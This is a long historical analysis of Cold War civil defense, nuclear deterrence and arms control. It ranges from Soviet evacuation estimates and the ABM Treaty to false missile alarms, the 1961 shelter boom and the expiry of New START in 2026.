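Relocation has to be judged differently because it would happen only in a crisis, when war might already be likely. By the planners' figures, if the chance of war was already above 21 percent, evacuating would reduce expected deaths even if it made war certain. If the attacker targeted evacuees, the threshold would be 47 percent. But in a milder crisis with a 2 percent chance of war, an evacuation that raised the chance to 10 percent would increase expected deaths. The decision would therefore depend on how likely war already was, which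 a president would have been least able to judge.

### The physicists' debate of 1976

Broyles and Wigner argued that the Soviet Union already had the advantage Americans were afraid to seek. They cited a study for the National Security Council in which a Soviet attack, aimed mostly at civilian targets, killed 45 percent of Americans. Evacuating the cities would reduce that to 11 percent, and $35 billion in blast shelters would reduce it to 5.5 percent. Wigner thought American missiles would kill only about 3 percent of the Soviet population if the Soviets evacuated their cities, although he acknowledged that American bombers could raise the toll considerably.

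Drell focused on the limited war that had revived official interest in civil defense. Schlesinger had told senators that a Soviet attack on American missile silos might kill only 800,000 people. Drell pointed out that this attack would destroy fewer than half the silos. An attack that destroyed 80 percent of them would kill about 18 million people and still leave the United States with some 210 land-based missiles, along with its bombers and submarines. Soviet leaders would gain little from either attack, whether or not Americans had shelters.

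Drell supported marking and stocking shelters as insurance against accidents, but not a national evacuation system. He argued that the Soviet Union might see evacuation rehearsals as preparation for a first strike. Broyles and Wigner agreed that it might, and asked why he had then said nothing about Soviet evacuation plans. Drell answered that there was no evidence of full-scale Soviet rehearsals, which emigrants would surely have reported. He also noted that Soviet civil defense manuals had copied bomb damage ranges from American sources and changed miles to kilometers without converting the numbers.

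Broyles and Wigner were right that a standard for judging civil defense should apply to both countries. Panofsky used the same point against supporters of American civil defense, arguing that if they saw Soviet shelters as a sign of aggressive intent, they could hardly claim that American shelters would provoke nobody. But Drell had the stronger argument about blackmail, because evacuation would not have protected Soviet cities from American submarines.

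### What Soviet civil defense could do

American intelligence agencies finished a long study of the Soviet program in 1977. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the White House staff, summarized it in the National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977). The Soviet Union had about 117,000 full-time civil defense workers and blast shelters for some 110,000 leaders. It could shelter at least 10 to 20 percent of its urban population.

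The Soviet program cost about 400 million rubles a year. Duplicating it in the United States would have cost about $2 billion, while the United States was spending less than $100 million on its own program. That comparison exaggerates the Soviet effort. According to the CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, about three-quarters of the $2 billion would have gone to personnel, whose pay the analysts calculated at American rates.

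The analysts estimated Soviet losses if the United States fired 2,200 weapons at economic targets:

| Time to prepare | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | More than 50 million | More than 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| More than 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

Nearly all the protection came from evacuation, so if the attack on the Soviet Union had been a surprise, the death toll in the second row would have been almost as high as in the first. American studies estimated that a large Soviet attack on an unprepared United States would kill 105 million to 165 million people, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. After a full Soviet evacuation, the estimated death tolls would have shown the imbalance that alarmed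 Nitze.

T. K. Jones, who later made the remark about shovels, estimated even lower Soviet losses in a 1977 study for Boeing. He calculated that 2 percent of the Soviet population, or about 5 million people, would die if evacuees followed the official plans and dug simple shelters. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied in 1978 that evacuation might hold deaths to 25 million to 35 million. But the agency estimated 70 million to 85 million deaths if the United States used its reserve weapons against the evacuees and exploded them at ground level, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

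The two estimates differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the American attack and protection from fallout. Jones assumed that people would dig shelters, while the agency assumed that one-third to two-thirds would have little protection. Jones's figure was possible if everything went well for the Soviet Union. A Soviet leader considering war could not have relied on it, because the United States would choose its targets after seeing where people had gone.

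The intelligence analysts similarly concluded that civil defense would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. They thought the leaders valued their program and believed it would improve the country's chance of survival. But the program could not prevent massive industrial damage and the breakdown of the economy, and the leaders could not be confident of how many people it would save. Huntington predicted that both alarmed and relaxed readers would find support for their views in the study.

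The program also grew more slowly than the analysts had expected. In 1977 they projected that the Soviet Union would be able to shelter 15 to 30 percent of its urban population by 1985. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) estimated the share at 11.2 percent in 1984 and projected almost no increase over the next ten years. Part of the difference may come from better counting. The analysts found no new civil defense effort in response to worsening relations after 1980, though they warned that their information was limited.

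The agencies still thought that evacuation could greatly reduce Soviet casualties. If the Soviet Union started a war after preparing fully, its immediate casualties might be as low as 30 million, compared with at least 162 million with little or no civil defense. Most of the agencies believed that Soviet leaders saw the civil defense program as an advantage over the United States. The State Department's analysts dissented, seeing no sign that Soviet leaders thought it added more than marginally to their strength.

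### Could anyone win a nuclear war?

Colin Gray and Keith Payne took the case for protection furthest in "Victory Is Possible", a 1980 article in *Foreign Policy*. They argued that the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war on behalf of its allies without a plan to win one. They proposed that American forces aim to destroy the Soviet government's control of the country. Counterforce strikes, civil defense, and missile and air defenses should limit American deaths to about 20 million, they wrote.

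Spurgeon Keeny, a former arms control official, and Panofsky replied in *Foreign Affairs* the following year. They argued that mutual assured destruction was a physical condition created by the number and power of the weapons on both sides, rather than a policy a government could abandon. In their view, new targeting plans and civil defense would still leave both populations hostage, and might persuade leaders that they could control a nuclear war.

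Twenty million deaths was a possible figure, and the 1978 relocation study gave almost the same number for its best case, which included blast shelters in the host areas. But the United States had neither the shelters nor the missile defenses, and the Soviet Union could have countered both, often for less than the United States would have spent building them. Gray and Payne described what a credible threat to start a nuclear war would require, but Keeny and Panofsky had the stronger case that the United States could not meet those requirements.

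### What the Soviet record shows

Interviews with former Soviet officers are strong evidence against the fear of a deliberate attack. John Hines and colleagues collected many of them in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on Soviet war plans, recalled a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of Soviet industry. When officers then asked Brezhnev to press a button launching missiles with dummy warheads, he was visibly shaken and asked several times whether it was safe.

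Danilevich was remembering events from two decades earlier, and former officers had reason to present their country as peaceful. But Hines and colleagues heard similar accounts from others. They concluded that American analysts had underestimated how thoroughly nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet leadership, and civil defense had evidently not made Brezhnev feel safe.

In *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), the historian Edward Geist used Soviet archives to compare the American and Soviet civil defense programs. He attributed their differences largely to domestic politics and institutions, rather than to a Soviet plan to win a nuclear war. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 tested the Soviet organization. Officials were reluctant to admit that Pripyat, a city of some 49,000 people beside the reactor, had to be evacuated, and they waited about 36 hours to do it. Buses then emptied the city in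 about three hours.

Soviet intelligence did treat civil defense activity as a possible warning of a first strike, as Drell had feared. In the early 1980s, the KGB ran a worldwide search for signs of an American attack. In February 1983 it instructed its London office to watch civil defense shelters, preparations to evacuate officials, and blood banks, according to documents that the defector Oleg Gordievsky later published. Soviet officers also told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff had for years planned to strike first if it became sure that an American attack was coming. But the KGB was looking for sudden changes, so shelters that had stood for years would have given it little evidence of an attack.

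During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy considered using evacuation in the way critics feared most, as preparation for an attack. He asked Steuart Pittman, the head of civil defense, whether the government could evacuate American cities within range of the Soviet missiles before invading Cuba. Pittman answered that most of the country's fallout protection was in the cities. Kennedy ordered no evacuation and settled the crisis without an invasion. Neither country ever evacuated its cities during a confrontation, so nobody knows whether the other would have waited or attacked first.

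## How did deterrence and arms control try to prevent war, and did they work?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, and since the late 1980s Washington and Moscow have dismantled most of their warheads. This is the best evidence that prevention worked, but it is weaker than it looks, because the Cold War would probably have ended without a nuclear war even if the chance of one had been 1 percent every year. On several occasions, errors also brought the two countries closer to a war that neither government wanted.

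### Retaliation that no first strike could prevent

In the 1950s many commentators thought nuclear weapons deterred war automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Soviets had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had only ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) answered that the bombers would never take off, because even in extremely strong shelters at ten separate bases, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a Soviet attack.

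Deterrence therefore depended on how many weapons could still reach their targets after a surprise attack. Each weapon would have to survive the attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy a target that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated.

By 1967 the United States had a large margin for such losses. McNamara reported that it kept more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and that 400 of them, if delivered, would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. If a surprise attack destroyed half of the alert weapons and a third of the rest failed on the way, about 730 would still arrive. Most of the 41 missile submarines were hidden at sea, where a Soviet first strike could not reach them.

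A secure force like this also makes a frightened leader less likely to attack, because striking first would do little to reduce the retaliation. Under Wohlstetter and Rowen's formula, a leader would have to be more than 90 percent sure of an attack before striking first if the enemy's first strike would kill 100 million people and its retaliation would kill 90 million. Wohlstetter compared a situation in which each side could disarm the other to a Western gunfight, where only the man who shoots first can expect to live.

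He also saw that protecting the weapons could make accidents more likely. Bombers that take off quickly are harder to destroy on the ground, but they can also take off on a false alarm. The Air Force addressed this with a "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers launched on a warning would turn back unless they received an order to continue. If crews had instead continued unless recalled, a single radio failure could have started a war.

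### What arms control was for

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first, even if that took more weapons, whereas traditional disarmament aimed to reduce the number of weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that enemies who distrusted each other completely still had interests in common. Both wanted to avoid false alarms and panic, and both could save money by not buying weapons that would cancel each other out.

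By this standard, a missile that could destroy a city but not another missile was a good weapon, because it could punish an attack but would be of little use in starting one. Schelling likened two such forces to an exchange of hostages. He admitted that experts would disagree about which weapons were stabilizing, and that new technology could overturn their conclusions before the diplomats finished negotiating.

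*The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article in the journal *Operations Research*, gave arms control three aims: making war less likely, limiting it if it came, and reducing the cost and risk of preparing for it. Damage limitation was therefore one of the original aims of arms control, but in missile defense it conflicted with the other two.

Some agreements dealt with accidents. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects detected by their warning systems.

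American deterrence policy also relied on the danger that arms control was supposed to remove. The United States wanted to protect West Berlin, which it could not defend with conventional forces. In July 1961 Schelling advised Kennedy that if nuclear weapons were used there, their purpose should be to frighten Soviet leaders, not to win the battle. Nitze later called this "a mug's game", because if one side used three weapons the other might use six, and so on until somebody decided to strike first with everything. Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling recommended both stability and the manipulation of risk at almost the same time. The United States pursued both, so its policy of prevention created some of the risk it was meant to reduce.

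### The ABM Treaty

In 1967 McNamara publicly repeated his view that the Soviet Union would build enough new missiles to cancel out a heavy missile defense, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He had explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that June over lunch at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents. A few months earlier, Kosygin had said publicly that defensive weapons were not a cause of the arms race.

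Within five years the Soviet government had signed a treaty based on McNamara's reasoning. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It also banned defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that these limits would help curb competition in offensive weapons and make war less likely.

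The treaty was meant to slow the arms race by removing uncertainty about each side's defenses. Planners who are unsure of the enemy's defenses tend to overreact by building extra weapons, as the Americans did in response to the Tallinn complex, and the enemy then responds to those weapons. If both sides have few interceptors, each knows roughly how many of its warheads would get through and can accept a limit on them.

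Limits on defenses were also meant to make a first strike less attractive. Interceptors, like shelters, work best against a weakened enemy. Two hundred interceptors could do little against 1,000 warheads but might stop most of the 100 that survived a surprise attack. Each government therefore agreed to leave most of its people undefended.

An Interim Agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and it explicitly allowed the United States to install Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles. A Poseidon typically carried ten warheads, so a submarine with 16 missiles could attack up to 160 targets.

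Both countries used this freedom to add warheads. In 1972 the United States had roughly 5,700 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union had roughly 2,500. By 1990 each had more than 10,000. The United States had justified putting multiple warheads on each missile mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, but the buildup continued after the treaty capped those defenses.

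The ABM Treaty therefore removed one reason for building warheads but left others, such as the wish to destroy the enemy's silos. The arms race might have been worse if both countries had built nationwide defenses. Milne (2017) found in *Hope Springs Eternal* that, despite the treaty, neither government ever settled on the view that its vulnerability was permanent, and both kept looking for new weapons or strategies to escape it.

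### Deep cuts, and the end of the treaties

The large reductions came as the Cold War was ending. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The 1991 START treaty limited each to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

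The timing suggests that better relations did more than the treaties to end the arms race, although the treaties let each side check what the other was doing. Missile defense could still block an agreement. At Reykjavik in 1986, President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted Reagan's missile defense research confined to the laboratory.

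In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build defenses against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But that same year the two countries signed another treaty to reduce their deployed warheads, and their arsenals kept shrinking for two decades. This counts against the strongest version of McNamara's argument, in which any American defense sets off a Soviet or Russian buildup. It is weaker evidence about large defenses, because the United States deployed only 44 interceptors. Russia did develop new weapons to evade missile defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says flew more than 14,000 kilometers in a 2025 test.

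New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits. As of December, no negotiations on a replacement had begun.

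China has never accepted limits on its arsenal, which is growing faster than any other country's. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, but Trump said that morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons.

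The long decline in warheads may be over. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. SIPRI expects the total, which includes retired warheads, to start rising in the coming years.

### Errors that deterrence could not prevent

Deterrence offered no protection against accidents or misjudgments, as Kennedy told Congress in 1961, and the Cold War produced several of both.

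On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped signaling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the Navy did not know the submarines it was hunting carried nuclear torpedoes. B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, told him that the condition for firing it, a ruptured hull, had not been met. Savitsky reversed the order and surfaced, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a newspaper report on documents released in 2002. Arkhipov's own 1997 account is more guarded, but the National Security Archive reads it as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo.

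The American warning system had its worst known failures in 1979 and 1980. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. According to a memorandum to President Carter, released by the National Security Archive, a false warning had entered the computers by mistake. The system automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later recalled that he was about to telephone the president when he learned the alarm was false, though an aide's notes suggest he may have confused two incidents.

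Another false alarm followed on June 3, 1980. Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, told Carter that the automated system would give more false warnings from time to time. But he saw "no chance" that anyone would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer information, according to Time.

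Brown's confidence had some basis, because each time officers checked the warning against other information and found no attack. False warnings were fairly common, but the alarms don't show that they usually came close to causing a launch. However, these alarms came when no Soviet attack seemed imminent, and officers might have believed them more readily during a crisis.

Even with the documents, it is hard to tell how close a near miss came to war. In 1984 the CIA concluded from the Soviet reaction to a NATO exercise the previous November that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed, writing that the United States might have placed relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

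### How much does survival prove?

If the risk of war is r in each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is:

chance of peace = (1 − r)^n

If the risk of war is 1 percent a year, the chance of war within 45 years is 36 percent, so peace is more likely than war. This table applies the formula to other yearly risks.

| Yearly risk of war | Chance of 45 years without one |
|---|---|
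| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 3% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

The absence of nuclear war is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, but it barely helps distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent. Someone who initially thought those two figures equally likely would now favor the lower one by only about three to two. The actual risk was probably concentrated in a few crises. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even.

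The absence of nuclear war also does not show what kept the peace. Gavin doubts that it was strategic stability, arguing that accidents, surprise attacks and arms races have rarely been the main causes of modern wars. Most historians now think that political decisions, not mobilization timetables, caused the First World War, and American leaders knew well before Pearl Harbor that war with Japan was likely. If he is right, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war mainly because neither government wanted anything enough to fight for it. But his examples come from before the missile age, and no government in 1914 had to decide within minutes whether a warning was real.

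Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war by breaking the path to it into steps. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, did this for a war that begins with a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, a rate of 6 percent a year, and assumed that one in three would do so. He gave such a crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that use a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent, or between 1 and 20 percent over 45 years. Almost all of that range comes from the last two guesses, for which there is very little historical data.

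In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, was 1 percent. These chances equal about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. Nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars, so there is no good way to tell which group is more accurate.

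### The damage limiters' reply

Supporters of damage limitation could accept nearly all of the case for deterrence. Wohlstetter, who did more than almost anyone to make that case, wrote that preventing war was the only way to be confident of avoiding enormous damage. But he also thought a war could start by accident or miscalculation, and that defenses and counterattacks might then mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million. McNamara, too, had once wanted forces that could limit the damage if deterrence failed "by accident or miscalculation", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*.

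Treaties and submarine fleets do not help survivors once deterrence has failed. If the yearly risk of nuclear war was 1 percent, defenses that could save the 70 million people in Wohlstetter's example would have saved about 25 million lives in expectation over 45 years. At 0.1 percent, they would have saved about 3 million. Even the lower figure is large, but both assume that the defenses worked and did not make war more likely.

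The reply is most persuasive for a small accidental attack. Between 1976, when Safeguard closed, and 2004, the United States could not have stopped even one long-range missile launched by mistake, although the ABM Treaty would have allowed a defense that might have stopped one.

The possibility that deterrence could fail suddenly also counts against some forms of damage limitation. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 lasted minutes, while crisis relocation needed days. If a mistake had led to war, only protection that was already in place could have saved many people. By then the United States had little such protection beyond some marked public shelters.

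## Did preparing to survive draw money or will away from prevention?

Critics said that civil defense used up money, made nuclear war seem acceptable, and won public support for a dangerous policy. They often made these charges together, but the evidence for each is different. Civil defense cost too little to take much money away from prevention. The shelter boom of 1961 seems to have frightened Americans more than it reassured them. Planners in the early 1950s did hope that civil defense would keep the public behind nuclear deterrence, but it probably did not do so for long.

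### How much money civil defense used

Between fiscal years 1962 and 1980, civil defense received about 1.4 percent as much money as strategic forces. This table compares the civil defense appropriations that Yoshpe lists with the Department of Defense's figures for strategic forces, both in 2012 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Civil defense | Strategic forces | Civil defense as a share of strategic forces |
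|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $2.20 billion | $89.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 1963 | $1.08 billion | $80.9 billion | 1.3% |
| 1965 | $0.83 billion | $51.8 billion | 1.6% |
| 1967 | $0.76 billion | $46.7 billion | 1.6% |
| 1969 | $0.42 billion | $54.3 billion | 0.8% |
| 1971 | $0.42 billion | $41.3 billion | 1.0% |
| 1973 | $0.42 billion | $35.9 billion | 1.2% |
| 1975 | $0.34 billion | $29.4 billion | 1.2% |
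| 1977 | $0.33 billion | $32.2 billion | 1.0% |
| 1979 | $0.31 billion | $25.5 billion | 1.2% |

Yoshpe's figures are in 1977 dollars, and consumer prices rose about 3.8-fold between then and 2012. The percentages are approximate because the Pentagon has its own price indexes. Even so, all 19 years of civil defense together cost less than half as much as strategic forces did in 1979 alone, the year in the period when spending on those forces was lowest.

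Published figures for the 1962 peak in civil defense funding differ. The usual figure is $207.6 million, the amount Congress approved at Kennedy's request. The Pentagon also took over $49.6 million from the previous civil defense agency, for a total of $257.2 million. Yoshpe's figure of $580 million in 1977 dollars fits only the larger sum. For 1961 and 1963 he multiplies the original amounts by about 2.25, which would turn $207.6 million into only $467 million.

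Figures for strategic spending also vary. In *Memorandum from Johnson to Bundy, June 21*, Charles Johnson told Kennedy's national security adviser that strategic spending was $9.5 billion in 1962, including work by the Atomic Energy Commission. McNamara had been using $15 billion, which Johnson said was "pulled out of the air." Pentagon staff could reach that figure only by counting tactical and carrier aircraft. Civil defense was 2.7 percent of the lower figure and 1.7 percent of the higher.

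McNamara did not want to spend much more than this. In his November 1965 Department of Defense draft, he recommended $184 million for civil defense in fiscal 1967, equal to 2.9 percent of the roughly $6.3 billion he recommended for strategic forces. The administration then asked Congress for $133.4 million and received $102.1 million.

### Would the money have gone to prevention?

Deterrence was already funded first. McNamara told President Johnson in the same draft that the United States must have enough assured destruction "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved." He would consider damage limitation only after that. Because the missiles and submarines that deterrence required were already paid for, cutting civil defense would have freed money for something else. Both budgets also shrank between 1962 and 1967, strategic forces by 48 percent and civil defense by 65 percent.

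Arms control needed little money. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, had a budget of roughly $10 million a year in the mid-1960s, about a tenth of the civil defense budget. The main obstacle to a broader test ban was disagreement with the Soviet Union over inspections, which more money would not have settled.

The legislators who cut civil defense were not trying to save money for prevention either. Truman requested about $1.54 billion for civil defense over three years and received $150 million. According to Blanchard, the program suffered for years because its first director, Millard Caldwell, had said offhand that complete protection would cost $300 billion. Albert Thomas, who controlled civil defense money in the House in the early 1960s, thought the country's corner drugstores already held an adequate stockpile of medical supplies. He also liked to repeat a Hamburg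 mayor's opinion that the safest place in an air raid was outdoors.

The charge that preparing to survive took money from prevention would have been stronger if the government had carried out its larger plans. Fallout shelters for everyone would have cost $5.2 billion over five years, with an annual cost about a sixth that of strategic forces. The charge is also stronger against bomber defense. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* put spending on continental defense at $7.8 billion for fiscal years 1962 to 1965, more than the five-year cost of the shelters, even though missiles could bypass much of that defense.

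By the 1980s, much of the civil defense budget had little to do with nuclear war. GAO found that in fiscal 1986 FEMA used the budget mainly to plan for natural and technological disasters.

In the better-documented cases involving political will, efforts at prevention weakened support for protection. Blanchard thinks the SALT I agreements were probably the main reason Nixon rejected a larger civil defense program in 1972. Both governments were agreeing to stay vulnerable, so even moderately effective shelters would have seemed inconsistent with the agreements.

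Civil defense may even have helped arms control by delaying missile defense. In 1963 McNamara told Congress that he would never recommend a missile defense without fallout shelters. The next year Senator Henry Jackson offered to move the shelter bill forward if President Johnson endorsed it, but Johnson never did. McNamara kept praising shelters while cutting their budget. Blanchard suspects that McNamara used shelters to delay missile defense by insisting on a condition he knew Congress would not meet. Blanchard is guessing from the pattern of McNamara's statements, but the guess fits McNamara's opposition to a full missile defense.

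### The shelter boom of 1961

If preparing for war made war seem acceptable, the effect should have been strongest in 1961, when more Americans thought about shelters than at any other time. Kennedy had already presented shelters as insurance. On July 25, with Soviet leaders threatening Western access to Berlin, he told a television audience of 50 million that he would soon let every citizen know how to protect his family. The country then had only about 1,500 home shelters, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980).

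Civil defense offices gave out 22 million copies of a booklet on building shelters. The number of government-approved shelter manufacturers rose from 40 to 120 in two months. Life magazine estimated that 94 percent of the population could survive an attack if everyone had a shelter. Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told newspaper readers that he had built a shelter for $30, but a brush fire later destroyed part of it.

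Some shelter builders did reason as the critics feared, arguing that a protected population would let the United States get tough with the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear blackmail. But fewer than one in a hundred homeowners decided to build a shelter. With about 33 million owner-occupied homes in the country, that implies fewer than about 330,000 shelters. A common later estimate is 200,000.

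American Heritage attributes the end of the shelter boom mainly to a moral argument. A hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep his neighbors out. L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics, wrote that a Christian could use violence to defend a full shelter. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called this "utterly immoral," and clergy around the country agreed with him.

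People also had simpler reasons not to build shelters. A prefabricated shelter cost around $2,000, about a third of a typical family's yearly income. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, where town leaders had promised to help, the water table was too high to dig a dry hole, and after three months nobody had built a shelter. A civil defense official who inspected 30 home shelters found that 27 fell below the minimum standard. The Berlin crisis also eased, and Blanchard reports that by early 1962 public concern was almost back to its earlier level. Nobody can now separate the effect of the moral objections from the effects of cost and fading fear.

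The boom gives little support to the claim that shelters made people comfortable with war. It began with a frightening speech and led people to discuss whether they would shoot their neighbors. It also made civil defense less attractive to politicians. Kennedy disliked the public argument so much that he decided to keep the program quiet from then on.

### Protests and polls

Civil defense drills turned some people into active opponents of nuclear weapons. From 1954 the government held a yearly national exercise called Operation Alert, and New York State made it a crime to refuse to take cover. In June 1955 police arrested more than two dozen pacifists, including the Catholic activist Dorothy Day, for staying in the park outside New York's City Hall during the drill. In 1960 about 500 people refused to take cover there, many of them mothers with young children. Around 2,000 protested in 1961,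 and the government never held the exercise again.

The protesters said the drills taught people to believe in a protection that did not exist. The pacifists who protested in 1955 already opposed nuclear weapons, so the drills were more an occasion for their protest than the reason for it. But many later protesters were new to politics, and a drill was the first time nuclear policy had required them to do something.

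Protests against civil defense could also help it. Blanchard writes that when peace and religious groups testified against the shelter bill in 1963, they annoyed a skeptical House subcommittee so much that its members came to support the bill.

Most Americans saw no conflict between protection and prevention. In 1963, 81 percent thought evacuation desirable, by Nehnevajsa's figures, and by September about 80 percent approved of the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. If both figures are right, at least three-fifths of the public held both views. The overlap was probably smaller among activists. In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw reported that antinuclear campaigners tended to think citizens could prevent a nuclear war, while survivalists tended to think they could survive one.

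*Some Ecological Contexts of Attitudes Concerning Issues of Civil Defense* (Nehnevajsa, 1983) analyzed interviews with 1,620 adults in late 1978. People in poorer counties rated their chances of surviving in a shelter higher than people in richer counties did and wanted to spend more on civil defense, but they also thought war more likely. These comparisons are between counties, so they do not prove that the same individuals held all three views. The survey covered threat, survival, cost and evacuation, but not arms control.

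### Did civil defense keep the public behind deterrence?

The sociologist Guy Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, gave the most developed version of the accusation about policy. He argued that deterrence had to be credible at home as well as in Moscow, because Americans would accept the risk of nuclear war only if they believed the results would be tolerable if deterrence failed. In his view, the government chose civil defense to persuade them of this.

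Oakes's main evidence is the material that planners wrote and displayed in the early 1950s. Project East River, a government-sponsored study completed in 1952, divided a nuclear attack into smaller and smaller tasks until each one looked manageable. In the same year the Alert America Convoy, three caravans of ten trucks each, took models and films of an atomic attack to about 70 cities. Its advertisements promised to show people how to "beat the bomb." Oakes also notes that the government planned to pay for protecting its own agencies while telling families to protect themselves. This difference is easier to explain if civil defense was meant to raise morale than if it was meant to save as many lives as possible.

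He makes a good case about what the planners intended, at least in part. It is less clear whether they persuaded anyone. About 1.1 million people saw the convoy, less than 1 percent of the population. The planners also wanted to alarm people, and the East River study warned that the public seriously underestimated the danger. If leaders thought deterrence depended on civil defense at home, it is hard to explain why Congress refused 90 percent of the money.

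The thesis also fits later decades less well. In 1979 Bardyl Tirana, who had run civil defense under President Carter, wrote that the country had no real defense against nuclear attack. He expected about 140 million Americans to die in a large war, and thought 30 years of civil defense might have added six to eight million survivors. Few people could have found this reassuring. Critics still made much the same accusation against Reagan's program in 1982, saying it was meant to make plans for nuclear war "acceptable to Americans."

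Two historians have found that civil defense could strengthen the will to prevent nuclear war. Heibel (2023), in *Unintended Protection Factor*, used government records and Chicago-area newspapers to argue that Americans learned about fallout from shelter booklets, seminars and design competitions, then used that knowledge to oppose nuclear testing. Robey (2017), in *The Atomic American*, found a similar pattern nationally. When officials told citizens that survival was their own responsibility, many answered that public safety was the government's job, and used what they had learned about nuclear science to challenge its policies.

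Shelter information probably strengthened the movement against nuclear testing, though the movement had started for other reasons. A booklet that explains why fallout kills people 100 miles from an explosion also gives them a reason to worry about tests in Nevada. But Americans had other sources of information about fallout. Fallout from the Bravo test of 1954 burned Japanese fishermen about 75 miles away, and the news spread long before the Atomic Energy Commission admitted in February 1955 that the test had contaminated 7,000 square miles. Opposition to testing was also strong before the United States and the Soviet Union suspended their tests in 1958, three years before the 22 million booklets went out.

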